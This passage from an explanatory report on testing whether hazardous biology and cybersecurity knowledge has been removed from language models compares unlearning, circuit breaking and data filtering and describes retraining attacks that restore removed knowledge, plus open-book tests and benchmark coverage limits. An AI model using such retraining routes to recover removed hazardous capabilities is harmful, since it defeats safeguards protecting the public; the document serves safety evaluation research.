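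The WMDP paper shows why the retraining material matters. Li and colleagues used their own unlearning method on a model, then restored its score on the cybersecurity questions by further training. The paper's text describes the training material as general computer science that they had set aside as harmless, but the graph's caption describes it as the hacking documents that the method was meant to make the model forget. Recovery after training on the harmless material would be good evidence that the model had kept the knowledge, whereas a model trained on the hacking documents could have learned it again.

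O'Brien and colleagues ran a clearer version by retraining models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. One model had undergone circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. It quickly regained its score on the biology questions. Text on other subjects could hardly have taught it the answers, so it must have kept much of what it knew. The filtered models' scores did not rise, and they stayed low through most attacks that trained the models directly on biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

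A successful removal should not necessarily bring the score down to chance (25%). The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still scored about 40% on the full biology test. Li and colleagues' unlearning method lowered Zephyr 7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3%. Zephyr is a different model, so the comparison is rough, but a score that far below 40% suggests that the method did more than undo the effect of reading the documents. The method also lowered the model's score on ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance.

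The documents WMDP supplies for removal may not cover its questions. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any word of seven or more letters from the right answer appeared anywhere in these documents. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model could lose everything it learned from these documents and still answer many of the questions from other training data.

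### From stored facts to useful help

Developers set safeguards according to how much a model could help someone do harm, whether it remembers its answers or infers them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. A total score that combines recall and inference is enough for such decisions, but it doesn't show which safeguard would help. Filtering the training data can reduce what a model remembers, but it does much less to limit what the model can infer from information in the prompt.

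O'Brien and colleagues used an open-book test to separate recall from inference. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. In the closed-book version, the model sees only the question. In the open-book version, it also sees the abstract, so it doesn't need to remember the fact.

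The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so a low closed-book score doesn't mean that a model can't use dangerous information. This matters because many models can now search the web. The researchers note that if a search tool can find the information, an attacker could also find it without the model. The model could still add something by explaining or combining what it finds. This test doesn't measure that, because the abstract contains the answer and the model only has to read it.

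A tester who wants to measure reasoning could supply the facts needed for a conclusion but leave out the conclusion. Suppose a model answers 30% of such questions correctly without the facts, 70% with them, and 95% when the prompt also states the conclusion. The rise from 30% to 70% would come from supplying facts the model had not stored or could not recall. The further 25 points would come from questions where the model had the facts it needed but reasoned incorrectly. The questions can be about a harmless field that requires the same kind of reasoning, and the supplied facts should not contain surface cues to the answer.

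Outsiders can't easily check how much filtering has achieved in commercial models. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers filter their training data to some degree. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the developers' public statements in 2025 and found that none of the developers had said precisely what they removed or how they measured success. Without a model trained on the unfiltered text, nobody can tell whether a low score is due to the filter.

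Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and giving trusted users, such as medical researchers, a version with the full knowledge. The developer could make the second version by training the filtered model further on the removed documents, which they expect to cost much less than training a new model from scratch. The developer would then have twin models at full size, and could measure directly how much of a hazard score depends on those documents.
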